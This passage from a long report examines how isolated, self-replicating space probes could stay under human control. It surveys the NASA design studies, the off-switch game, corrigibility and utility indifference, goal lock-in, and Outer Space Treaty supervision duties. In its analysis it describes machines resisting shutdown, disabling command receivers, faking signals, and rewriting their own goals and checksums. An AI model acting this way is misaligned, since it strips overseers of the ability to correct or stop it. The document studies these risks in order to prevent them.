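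Freitas and Zachary distinguish growth, in which one machine gets larger, from replication, in which it makes a separate machine. A maximum size would limit a factory's growth but not the number of new factories. To limit that number, a designer would also have to limit how many copies each factory could make and how many generations could follow.

### Whether people could switch it off

The 1980 team intended the lunar factory to remain under human control, with people on Earth remotely changing its products, reprogramming it and redesigning its successors. Communication with the Moon is quick, so the factory would not be isolated. In NASA's *Realization*, the chapter on how to begin, the team recommended conducting the first such mission near Earth, partly so that people could intervene if necessary.

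The same chapter suggests another means of control, although the team discussed it for economic reasons. At first, it might be more practical for the factory to make most of its parts and receive the rest from Earth. If the factory could not copy itself without some of the delivered parts, people could end its reproduction by stopping the deliveries, even if it disobeyed their commands. A probe at another star would have to make everything itself, so its makers could not use this method.

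The team treats control of larger, more independent systems as less certain. Since people could not foresee everything that might go wrong, the machines would need goals and the ability to solve their own problems. They would repair one another and resist corrupting commands from other machines or from outside.

Those abilities could interfere with an off switch. A shutdown order from Earth is a command from outside, and a machine that has obeyed it may look broken to its neighbours, which would then try to repair it. NASA's team asked how machines should recognise hostile signals and how people should secure control messages, but left both questions for later work. It also suggested that sufficiently sophisticated machines might become so like people that humans would have no right to command them and should "quietly emancipate them".

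### Evolution among machines

The team also saw natural selection as a threat to control. If one machine's program changed so that it neglected its other work and concentrated on making copies of itself, its offspring would inherit the change, and the new type would gradually take over the population.

If 1,000 ordinary self-replicating machines doubled in number every two years, and the descendants of a single altered machine doubled every year, the altered type would catch up with the ordinary one in about 20 years. It would only need to copy itself faster, even if it were neither hostile nor intelligent.

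The team expected more complicated behaviour to evolve in the same way. Machines that helped their relatives and dismantled strangers would leave more descendants than machines that helped everyone. Other machines could then obtain repairs and energy by faking the signals of kinship, which would favour machines that could detect the deception.

An intelligent self-replicating machine can read and change the program it passes on to its copies, whereas an animal's experience does not rewrite its genes. The machine could therefore pass on a change to its mandate as easily as an improved design for a drill.

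### Von Tiesenhausen's three layers

Georg von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, proposed a barrier of this kind. His *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982) divides the control of a self-replicating factory into three layers.

- The *autonomous* layer keeps the internal machinery in balance. It compares incoming readings with a stored model of normal operation and corrects any difference.
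- The *external* layer responds to the surroundings with stored programs. It ignores signals below a set threshold, so that minor events do not disrupt the factory. It can also learn a response to a new situation, which then becomes part of its fixed program.
- The *intelligent* layer reasons, makes decisions and handles situations that no stored program covers. Von Tiesenhausen considers it optional and expects most factories to manage without it.

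The intelligent layer has no access to the autonomous layer and may only coordinate and strengthen the work of the external layer. A bad judgement by the intelligent layer therefore could not directly stop the processes that keep the factory running. The Glass Box proposal for small satellites follows a similar principle.

In the plan, many identical factories form a field, and several fields with different products can form a larger complex. Only the highest level has an intelligent layer, so that separate intelligences do not issue conflicting orders.

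In von Tiesenhausen's design, copies receive less authority than the first factory, which holds the master plan and passes on only the programs that its subordinates need. Controls over the whole field of factories stop growth at the planned capacity and reprogram any factory whose instructions have changed by mistake. He also suggests that factories could dismantle their copying equipment when they no longer need it. A software error alone could not then restart copying, though he would let factories convert other machinery to replace that equipment.

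This structure makes a faulty copy easier to correct, but it depends heavily on the original. If the master plan changed, the field's controls might spread the change to every factory while appearing to correct errors. The original would need protection that the copies did not, such as storing the master plan in memory that nothing aboard could rewrite.

Von Tiesenhausen's basic requirement for each factory is that it keep itself fully working in all foreseeable circumstances, and this normally takes priority over every other requirement. A command to shut down conflicts with it. He explains in some detail how machines could manage one another, but says very little about how people would overrule them. He lists the scope of human intervention, its form and its place in the control system among the unsolved problems.

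### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any intelligent species engaged in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor", as *Chapter 6 More Recent Developments* quotes him. The species would send these machines to other stars, where each could make more, so it would pay only for the first few. Tipler called them von Neumann probes and took their absence from the solar system as evidence that no such species exists in the galaxy.

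Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. Wiley (2011) summarises their objection in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. A change in one probe's program might lead its descendants to attack their makers, or to escape every limit on reproduction and convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

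Tipler had already conceded that programs could change by accident. He thought engineers could build in restrictions that would stop an altered copy from working. A *checksum*, a short number calculated from the whole program, might be enough, because it almost always changes if any part of the program does.

Wiley supports Tipler with two comparisons. Computer memory leaks charge and has to refresh every bit many times a second, yet uncorrected errors are very rare. Human cells divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, while exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ copies, one for each star. Wiley concludes that the risk of a runaway probe should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even without help from engineering.

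The comparison with cancer is weak. It assumes that copying a probe is no more likely to go wrong than dividing a cell, although a probe is far larger than a cell and may have nobody nearby to check it. The body also has other defences that act on a cell after it divides. Cancer kills one person, whereas Sagan and Newman feared for whole civilisations, so even a much smaller probability of failure might be too high.

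Wiley also argues that advanced probes would be intelligent enough to recognise dangerous offspring. He says that people who cannot imagine wise human explorers turning into a galactic cancer should not expect it of the probes. But intelligence would not ensure that a probe kept its sender's goals. An intelligent probe might deliberately change its mandate and consider the change an improvement.

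Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised a different objection, that some altered probes might prey on the others and slow the exploration down. Wiley replies that the predators could rarely catch unaltered probes, because those probes would keep moving outward at full speed and the predators would also have to stop to reproduce. This reply defends the speed of exploration, but it does little to address concerns about what the predators would do in the space they had already reached.

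Sagan and Newman make a good case for caution, but their explanation for the absence of probes is weaker. It requires every civilisation that could have sent probes here to have held back, since a single exception could have filled the galaxy. An originator can decide whether to launch without settling that question, but it needs to know how reliably its own probes would copy themselves.

### When each copy is slightly worse

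Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that probes would eventually fail even if their software never changed. A slightly inaccurate machine makes slightly inaccurate parts, from which it builds a worse machine. Living cells face a similar problem, because the structures that make their proteins consist partly of proteins. In models of cells, if accuracy is below a certain threshold, it falls with each generation until the process collapses, which is called *error catastrophe*. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level.

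Kowald illustrates the collapse with a simple formula. If each generation keeps a fraction *q* of its parent's quality, the quality after *n* generations is

*S* = *q*ⁿ.

He sets *q* at 0.95 and assumes that copying stops when quality falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years from home.

The probes also slow down long before they stop. In the model, the time needed to build a copy is proportional to 1/(*S* − 0.1). It starts at 500 years and reaches about 15,000 years by the fortieth generation. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

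Under the formula, any *q* below 1 leads to collapse, but Kowald accepts that better quality control could prevent this. He doubts that designers would choose it, because high accuracy slows copying and people with limited lifespans want results soon. He expects them to prefer a probe that reproduces quickly and accurately enough to visit the nearest stars.

This reasoning assumes that designers care only about what the probes discover. A designer who feared what a faulty probe might do to others would have another reason to improve accuracy, or might welcome a design that wore out after a few dozen generations. An AI without a human lifespan might not share the preference for quick results.

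Error correction is a strong defense against errors in a probe's instructions, because a computer can compare two digital copies bit by bit. It does not directly address the errors in machinery that Kowald describes. Engineers would have to keep each generation's tools accurate by measuring them against something that did not come from the parent machine, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light.

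### How accurately a mandate must copy

Similar arithmetic applies to the instructions. Suppose that each copying alters the mandate with probability *p* and that nothing corrects the change. If the errors are independent, the chance that a line of *n* copies ends with the original mandate is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of an alteration at each copying | After 10 copies | After 100 copies | After 1,000 copies |
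|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for a single copy, but after 100 successive copies the mandate has probably changed. To keep a 99% chance that the mandate is unaltered at that point, the error rate per copy must be no more than about 0.01%.

These figures describe one line of descent, but Sagan and Newman worried about any dangerous probe anywhere. For a 99% chance that none of 10¹¹ copyings altered the mandate, *p* would have to be about 10⁻¹³, a billion times lower. If altered probes reproduced faster, they would also make up a larger share of the population than the table suggests.

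Engineers could reach such rates for accidental changes. Suppose each probe carried three copies of its mandate and followed the version shared by at least two. If each copy had a 1% chance of error per generation, the chance that two or more were wrong would be about 0.03%. If the probe also restored any faulty copy each generation, the chance that the mandate remained unaltered after 100 generations would rise from 37% with a single copy to 97%.

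A 64-bit checksum does better still and would miss a random error about once in 18 billion billion cases. Von Tiesenhausen's arrangement avoids most of the problem by keeping an original for comparison, so a mistake in one factory need not pass to the next. Interstellar probes could not consult an original left at home, but each could carry a protected copy.

All these methods assume that the checking equipment works and that the probe cannot ignore it. They also protect only the wording of the mandate. A checksum would not have detected the goal drift that models inherited in Menon and colleagues' experiments, because the drift came from another agent's record. If a probe passed its memories to its offspring along with its mandate, the offspring might follow the same mandate differently.

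Checksums could also miss deliberate changes. A Philosopher that rewrote its goals would calculate a new checksum for them, and its descendants would then copy the new goals very accurately.

### Machines nobody has built

The 1980 team was far too optimistic about its timetable. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a summary of the study, discusses the technology needed to make the missions feasible by the end of the twentieth century. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro had earlier laid out a 20-year development programme in *Self-replicating systems*. In NASA's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team urged the agency to have a lunar factory operating early in the twenty-first century, but no such factory exists.

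The team also proposed a much simpler demonstration, in which a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and estimated that it would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that researchers achieved a significant portion of this 22 years later, with small Lego-based devices made from four complex parts. Assembling these ready-made parts was far easier than making a computer from lunar soil would be.

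The designs are vaguest about the software that would make decisions. Hein and Baxter note that an early plan for a self-replicating interstellar probe gave no details of the AI it would need. Von Tiesenhausen did not estimate how much computing his three layers would take. In 1980 the team admitted that nobody could say at the outset "just what the final system should be like", and that the team did not know how small a fully autonomous factory could be.

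Hein and Baxter draw on fiction as well as engineering. In one story they discuss, Vernor Vinge's *Long Shot*, an AI on a 10,000-year voyage forgets its mission as its components fail, until a backup memory restores it. The failure is plausible, but Vinge invented both the failure and the rescue, so the story is not evidence of how likely either would be.

A design study can expose a conflict before anyone builds the machine, such as a duty to stay in working order that clashes with an order to shut down. It cannot give a realistic value for *p*, because no one has a series of self-copying factories to measure. How long the probes last in Kowald's model depends on assumed values. They stop after 45 generations with *q* at 0.95, but would last for about 460 with *q* at 0.995.

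Hein and Baxter consider testing mandatory before an interstellar launch. They suggest simulations and missions within the solar system, preferably in its outer reaches, where signal delays make it hard for people to intervene. Even at Neptune, a signal takes only about four hours each way, so engineers could still correct a serious mistake the same day.

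## The theory of delegating to an agent that cannot be recalled

Before a machine leaves for good, its makers have to decide how much to leave to its judgement. Economists study a similar decision, in which a *principal*, such as an employer, chooses how much discretion to give an *agent* who knows more than she does but may want something different. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) traces the question to Bengt Holmström, who asked it in the late 1970s.

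A fixed rule goes wrong when circumstances change in ways its author did not expect. A probe ordered to photograph a planet's northern half will keep doing so after dust has covered that half. If the probe can choose its own targets, it can turn to the south, but it may also favour targets that are easy to photograph over those its makers care about.

In this branch of economics, the principal cannot pay the agent to behave well and can only decide which actions to permit. This fits a probe, which cannot be paid either. Holmström worked out when it is best to permit a single unbroken range of actions. He also showed that the agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's, according to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) explains that Alonso and Matouschek later found a condition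 under which it is best to permit either a single action or a single range.

Letting the agent choose from a range of actions helps the principal only if the agent's preferences depend on circumstances. Otherwise the agent picks the same action whatever it observes, and the principal gains nothing from its knowledge (*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, 2022). A self-replicating machine whose only goal was to make copies would be such an agent.

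### Permissions without a forecast

To choose the range, a principal normally needs to know how often each situation will arise, but the maker of an interstellar probe may have no idea. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents the circumstances. The principal's best action is θ, but the agent prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and θ, and she aims to minimize the worst-case loss.

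If she allows every action from 0 to 1, the agent overshoots by up to *b*, so her worst loss is *b*². If she allows only the action ½, her worst loss is ¼, which occurs when θ is 0 or 1. Full discretion is therefore best when *b* is at most ½, and no discretion is best when *b* is larger. No intermediate set of permitted actions does better, as long as she chooses one set without randomizing.

She can reduce her worst expected loss by choosing the permission at random. Suppose *b* is ½. With probability one third she allows only the action ¼, and otherwise she allows anything from ½ to 1. Her worst expected loss then falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, because each permission keeps the loss small in cases where the other would make it large.

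The best rule that He and colleagues found reduces it to about 0.17. The rule always allows one low default action, forbids the actions just above it, and usually allows a range of higher actions whose limits are random. An agent that would prefer slightly more than the default has to settle for the default, and departs from it only when circumstances call for a large change.

This rule stays optimal even if the principal knows only an upper limit on *b*. That is useful for AI, since nobody can measure a learned system's bias exactly. But the guarantee holds only on average over the random draws, and an originator with one probe draws only once. The model also covers a single decision, so it doesn't account for bias that grows over time.

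### Three ways to run a probe at Proxima Centauri

A simple model can add time. Suppose a probe near Proxima Centauri has one dial to set, and the best setting wanders at random with a variance of 1 a year. After *t* years, the squared distance between the best setting and the original one averages *t*. The loss is the squared distance between the setting the probe uses and the best one. The originator has three options:

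- **A fixed rule.** The probe keeps the setting that was best at the start, and loses *t*.
- **Delayed instructions.** People on Earth choose the setting from the probe's reports. Their data are 8.5 years old when an instruction takes effect, so the loss levels off at 8.5. Until the first instruction arrives, the probe follows the fixed rule.
- **Discretion.** An agent aboard sees the best setting but prefers one that is higher by *b*. Its preference also drifts at random, with a variance of 0.25 a year, so it loses *b*² + 0.25*t*.

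| Years on station | Fixed rule | Delayed instructions | Discretion, *b* = 2 | Discretion, *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.25 | 9.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 | 10.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 8.5 | 7 | 12 |
| 18 | 18 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.5 | 14 | 19 |

With *b* = 3, discretion beats the fixed rule after year 12 but never beats the delayed instructions. With *b* = 2, discretion is the best option from about year 5 to year 18. After that, the agent has drifted so far that instructions based on 8.5-year-old data do better. Even an agent with no bias at the start would do worse than those instructions after 34 years.

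Whether to grant the agent discretion depends heavily on the communication delay. On Mars, instructions based on data 44 minutes old would lose less than 0.0001, so discretion would be worth granting only for decisions that cannot wait. If contact ends altogether, the choice is between the rule and the agent, and the agent eventually does better, provided its goals drift more slowly than the world around it changes. Nobody knows whether a learning machine would meet that condition, because researchers have measured goal drift only over short runs.

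The model leaves out several things that could reverse its results. It assumes the agent can see everything that affects the best setting, but a probe cannot see a new law on Earth. Suppose half of the wandering comes from changes at home that the agent never hears about. The agent's loss becomes *b*² + 0.75*t*. The loss from instructions falls to about 6.4, because news from home is only 4.25 years old when it reaches the probe. The agent with *b* = 2 is then never the best option.

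Drift may also have a steady direction, since Saebo and colleagues' coding agents drifted most easily towards values from their training. If the agent with *b* = 2 moved 0.5 further from its originator's wishes every year, its loss in year 18 would be 121, compared with 8.5 under random drift.

The three options can also be combined. In year 18, when the agent and the instructions do equally badly, setting the dial halfway between their choices would cut the loss to 4.25, because their errors are unrelated. But an agent that knew about the averaging could request a more extreme setting so that the average landed on the one it preferred. Restricting the agent to a range around the latest instruction is harder to exploit, since the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

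Finally, the model treats every action as reversible, like turning a dial. It leaves out actions that destroy the probe or contaminate a planet, for which a low average loss would be little comfort. It also assumes that the probe obeys any instruction it receives, which an agent with its own goals might not do.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have reason to let a person overrule it. In their model, a robot that aims to do what is best for a human is considering an action. The human knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

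Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 6, because a rational human would stop the action if it was bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone.

Real people make mistakes, so the paper also covers a human who sometimes chooses wrongly. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

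Δ = σ² *E*[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that she lets the action proceed, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is unsure what she wants and if her choices are a good guide to her preferences. A toddler's choices are a poor guide, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

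*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking for permission and be of little use (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a probe that has to explore and repair itself would have a great many.

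### When no answer comes

If nobody can answer, the outcome of waiting does not depend on whether the action is good. In the formula, π′ is then zero, which leaves −|μ| Pr(*C*). This is never positive, so the robot has no incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to an off switch that lightning might trip.

In the earlier example, a robot that treated silence as approval would have an expected payoff of 2, the same as if it had acted at once. If it treated silence as refusal, its payoff would be 0. It would therefore act despite a 40% chance of doing harm, because uncertainty makes it cautious only when somebody can resolve that uncertainty.

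A long delay has a similar effect. Freedman and Gleave showed that the original result holds only if asking does not reduce the payoff, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). If each year of waiting reduced the payoff by 0.5, the 8.5 years needed to send a question from Proxima Centauri and receive an answer would reduce it by 4.25. Waiting would then be worth 1.75, and the robot would do better to act.

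Garber and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine does. In their main example, an AI has to delete files from a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. The human knows which system the computer runs, and the AI knows which one its code was written for.

| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
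|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the AI always waits for approval, the human cannot tell which code it has, so she does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average result of 1. If the AI runs the old-system code without asking and waits only with the new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI act without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same outcome.

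They also proved that if the AI knows everything the human knows, at least one optimal plan never has it wait. An originator who prepared a probe by loading everything she knew into it would therefore also remove its reason to consult her if contact returned soon afterwards. It would regain that reason only as she learned things it did not know.

Better communication can lead an AI to defer to the human less often. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the human. But on a limited link, adding one possible message can change the best plan from always waiting for the human to hardly ever waiting. These results cover a single decision where asking the human carries no penalty, so they show that this can happen on a slow link to a probe but don't show how often it would.

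Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide alone. An isolated machine must rely entirely on those other sources, such as its launch records, and nobody checks its conclusions.

### Corrigibility with nobody to obey

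Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues doubted in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty would be enough to make an AI accept correction. They imagined an AI that had to maximise people's inner satisfaction but was unsure what produced it. It would willingly study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty about the facts would not correct the mistake its makers made in telling it how to judge what is right.

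"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and lists four minimum conditions. Isolation affects each one differently.

| Condition | What remains when no overseer can signal |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or switch it off | Nothing to do until contact returns |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Keep honest records for anyone who reads them later |
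| Repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage | Repair only, because no report can get through |
| Stay correctable while building new systems or rewriting itself | The whole condition, with nobody to check it |

A simple machine such as Voyager executes a valid command because it cannot consider doing otherwise. A more capable agent might work out that it will achieve less of its goal if somebody switches it off. Its makers could reward it for shutting down on request, but too small a reward would leave it with a reason to prevent the request, and too large a reward would give it a reason to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming.

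Under *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, an agent that shuts down receives a reward exactly equal to what it would have expected to achieve by continuing. Soares and colleagues proved that, in their version, such an agent obeys a shutdown order and will not sacrifice even a little to make the order more or less likely.

The same proof shows that an agent with utility indifference will not give up any utility to keep its off switch working. If it built construction machines, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make them obey shutdown orders. On a probe short of power, it would turn off the command receiver to run one more instrument. Utility indifference therefore fails the two conditions that matter most when a system is out of contact, repairing its safety measures and passing them on to the machines it builds.

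An indifferent agent also plans as if nobody will ever press its off switch, which can lead it to press the switch itself. In one example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It builds an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. Because it counts only the cases where the switch isn't pressed, it now expects 10 instead of 5. A probe that reasoned this way might arrange to shut itself down whenever a planet turned out to have little value for its goal, and nobody would be there to restart it.

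Ordering the agent to protect its off switch above all else would not solve the problem, because it might use most of its resources repeatedly checking that the switch worked. Near Earth, somebody would notice and tell it to stop, but nobody could do so once it was out of contact. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that satisfied all their requirements.

### An overseer the machine only believes in

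*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) starts from evidence that AI models behave better when they think they are being tested. It proposes training them in a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the universe is a simulation whose operator sees everything and runs it for the sake of humanity. An AI that held this view would believe it was always observed, even with no human overseer, and would expect its own existence to end if humanity lost its value to the operator.

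Habdank illustrates the loyalty he has in mind with a self-replicating probe, which is free to decide how to carry out its mission but not to abandon it, though nobody is in contact to enforce this. He proposes experiments but has no results yet. He accepts that the threat of an observer works only on an AI that believes the observer exists, and that the most badly misaligned systems may be the least likely to believe it. The belief would also have to survive decades of evidence that nobody intervenes, although the worldview includes the claim that interventions are rare.

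### Fixing the goals for good

If no overseer can correct a machine, its maker might try to ensure that its goals never change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that this will become possible with artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they do not claim that this is likely or desirable.

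Storing a goal is easier than applying it to new situations. Error correction can keep the goal's wording intact, as it could for a probe's mandate, but the wording may not settle a case its writers never considered. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving a whole mind that understands the goal, either an AI or a digital copy of a human brain, and asking it how the goal applies.

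That mind would have to keep learning, and error correction cannot prevent changes that come from processing new information correctly. To limit such changes, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision and give it only the facts it needed. It could also brief several copies differently and have them vote. Voting would correct for occasional independent mistakes, but not for a flaw that every copy shared.

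Much of this would be difficult aboard a single probe. The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe dominates its world and keeps copies in many places, while one collision could destroy every copy on a spacecraft. A fresh copy on a probe might also have to rely on the old system's record, and could inherit its drift, as some models did in Menon and colleagues' experiments. Finnveden and colleagues add that a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from anything that might change their values, but a probe sent to explore cannot avoid the unfamiliar.

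If freezing did work, it could help a lot. In the dial model, an agent with *b* = 2 and no drift would lose 4 every year, and from year 4 onward it would do better than both the fixed rule and the delayed instructions. People at home could also plan around a frozen agent more easily, because they could predict its goals without hearing from it.

But freezing an agent keeps whatever bias it has at that moment. With *b* = 10, the frozen agent would lose 100 every year, and for the first century it would do worse than a fixed rule that used nothing the probe observed. People usually find mistakes in a mandate by watching its results. By then, as Soares and colleagues would predict, a machine with permanent goals would have good reason to reject the correction. Finnveden and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that stable institutions could threaten humanity's whole future if their values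 were badly chosen and too inflexible.

A machine could also keep its goal but accept a persuasive, mistaken argument about what the goal requires. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme remedy of forbidding any reasoning that might change the machine's values. This ban would end progress in philosophy and prevent the machine from discovering that its original instructions were wrong.

An originator could instead fix the procedure for changing the goals and leave the goals open. Finnveden and colleagues mention making decisions democratically and doing what a particular group of people would have wanted as aims that an institution might preserve. While the link lasts, a probe could follow such a procedure by accepting changes from an authority named in its mandate. Once contact ends, it could only consult a stored model of the people who launched it, and it could not learn whether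 their grandchildren disagreed with them.

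## Legal analysis of the duty to supervise space activities

In most areas of international law, a state is not responsible for what a private company does. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes an exception for space and requires states to keep supervising private missions after launch. Lawyers disagree about what this duty means, and their disagreement matters more when neither the company nor its government can command the probe.

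### Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty

Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", according to the text in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*.

The duty to supervise space activities was a compromise. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space. It accepted private companies after states agreed to authorise and supervise them and to take responsibility for any damage, as Montgomery (2018) recounts in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*.

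A state must also ensure that its national activities comply with the rest of the treaty. Article II, for example, forbids states to appropriate any part of space. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), written by a working group of specialists, therefore argues that a state could not use an AI to take control of an area of the Moon and keep others out. If a self-expanding lunar factory did this without being told to, its state would still be responsible.

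Article VII makes the *launching state* liable for damage. This can be the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, or the state whose territory or facility the launch uses. One launch can have several launching states, and a victim can claim from any of them.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space, according to the text in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Control here means legal authority, which does not depend on contact with the object, so the United States will keep its authority over Voyager 1 after the probe can no longer receive commands.

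Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also requires a state to consult others before going ahead with an activity it has reason to believe would interfere harmfully with theirs. Other states may also request consultation, according to the text from the International Law Association's American Branch (2023).

A machine with broad discretion could make this duty to consult ineffective. If a probe at Proxima Centauri decided to drill into a planet, its state would learn of the plan more than four years later, probably after the drilling had finished. Until then, the state would have had no reason to expect interference, and so no reason to consult anyone. It would do better to consult before launch on the range of things the probe might decide to do.

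### Proving fault when a machine made the choice

The Liability Convention of 1972 fills in the details of Article VII and sets two standards of liability. If a spacecraft causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is liable even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state is liable only if the damage was due to its own fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The state making the claim has to prove that fault.

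The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk attributes the difference partly to who has the technology (in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*). People on the ground might have no way to find out why a spacecraft fell on them. Two states that both operate spacecraft are more equal in this respect.

The Convention does not define fault or set a standard of care. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, notes that the drafters left both out deliberately, because accidents in space seemed unlikely at the time and agreeing on a standard could have delayed the treaty for years.

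That gap is a bigger problem when software makes the decisions. Suppose a probe changes course to avoid debris and hits a satellite. If it followed fixed rules, as Voyager does, engineers could find the rule that caused the turn and judge whether a competent person would have written it. If it learned how to respond, nobody wrote the rule, and the software may have changed since anyone tested it. Li adds that one AI might analyse the data while another acts on it, so investigators would first have to work out which had failed.

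A state could argue that it was not negligent because no person chose the manoeuvre. The International Institute of Space Law's working group suggests that the fault might lie in how people programmed, tested or deployed the system. It also reports a simpler view, that lawyers should treat an AI malfunction like any other software fault and apply existing product liability law.

Either approach could work for a satellite that fails in its second year, when the test records and the engineers are still available. But after decades of isolation, the last relevant human decisions might be thirty years old. The fault standard may even favour an operator who gives up contact early, because a claimant can clearly fault an operator for ignoring a warning but has less conduct to criticise if the operator never received one. Courts could correct this by treating the decision to give up contact as a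 possible fault in itself.

### What counts as continuing supervision

On the strictest reading, a state supervises a probe only while somebody can step in and change what it does. Von der Dunk describes practice close to this, in which he expects national monitoring to concentrate on the equipment for controlling a spacecraft remotely and whether it is good enough. He also says the original rule assumed governments would know enough about the technology to control private missions effectively. But he does not claim that the treaty requires a live link.

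This requirement would be very hard to meet, because help from Earth arrives in time only if 2*d* + *c* < *h*. A private lander would fail this test during its descent to Mars, and a private Mars orbiter would fail it for nearly two weeks whenever the Sun blocked its signals. States are unlikely to accept an interpretation that puts them in breach each time this happens.

Under a second reading, states can meet the duty mainly through licences. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, approved a lunar mission by the company Moon Express. Montgomery reports that the FAA considered the duty of continuing supervision satisfied because it could enforce the statements the company had made in its application.

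The FAA had been less accommodating in 1999, when the company INTRASPACE wanted to launch a nuclear-powered space tug. In a draft letter, the agency said that it could find no government body with continuing control over the tug's operation in orbit, and that it would not license the launch without a favourable review. In both cases the FAA looked for an authority that would last beyond launch day, but it did not require anyone to be able to steer the spacecraft.

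Montgomery points out that "continuing" supervision can vary in frequency. Some agencies inspect a business every day, some once a year, and some only after an accident. In her view, all of these could satisfy the treaty.

The licensing reading fits deep space better, but a licence binds the company, so it controls the probe only as long as the company does. If a probe out of contact departed from what its owner promised in the application, the regulator could fine the owner, but the probe would carry on as before. And the treaty mentions supervision as well as authorisation, which would hardly have been necessary if a review before launch were enough.

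A workable compromise would be for the state to supervise for as long as supervision can achieve something. While the link lasted, the state could require regular reports, check them against the licence and order changes. Before launch, it would also review what the machine would do once contact ended, because it could not correct that part of the mission later. The treaty's wording neither rules this out nor clearly supports it.

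A similar dispute exists over "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in discussions of autonomous weapons. The International Institute of Space Law's working group notes that one state might want a person to supervise the weapon throughout its life, while another might consider responsible programming enough.

### Whether the duty binds companies directly

Montgomery argues that American agencies cannot use Article VI to stop a private mission, because the article is not *self-executing*. Under US law, such a provision becomes enforceable domestically only after Congress passes a law to carry it out.

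She relies on two Supreme Court cases. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a treaty with Spain provided that certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", and the Court held that Congress had to act before the grants took effect. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that the president could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice on state courts without legislation. Article VI is also worded as a future obligation, since private activities "shall require" authorisation. It leaves open which activities need supervising and how closely, which she considers choices for Congress.

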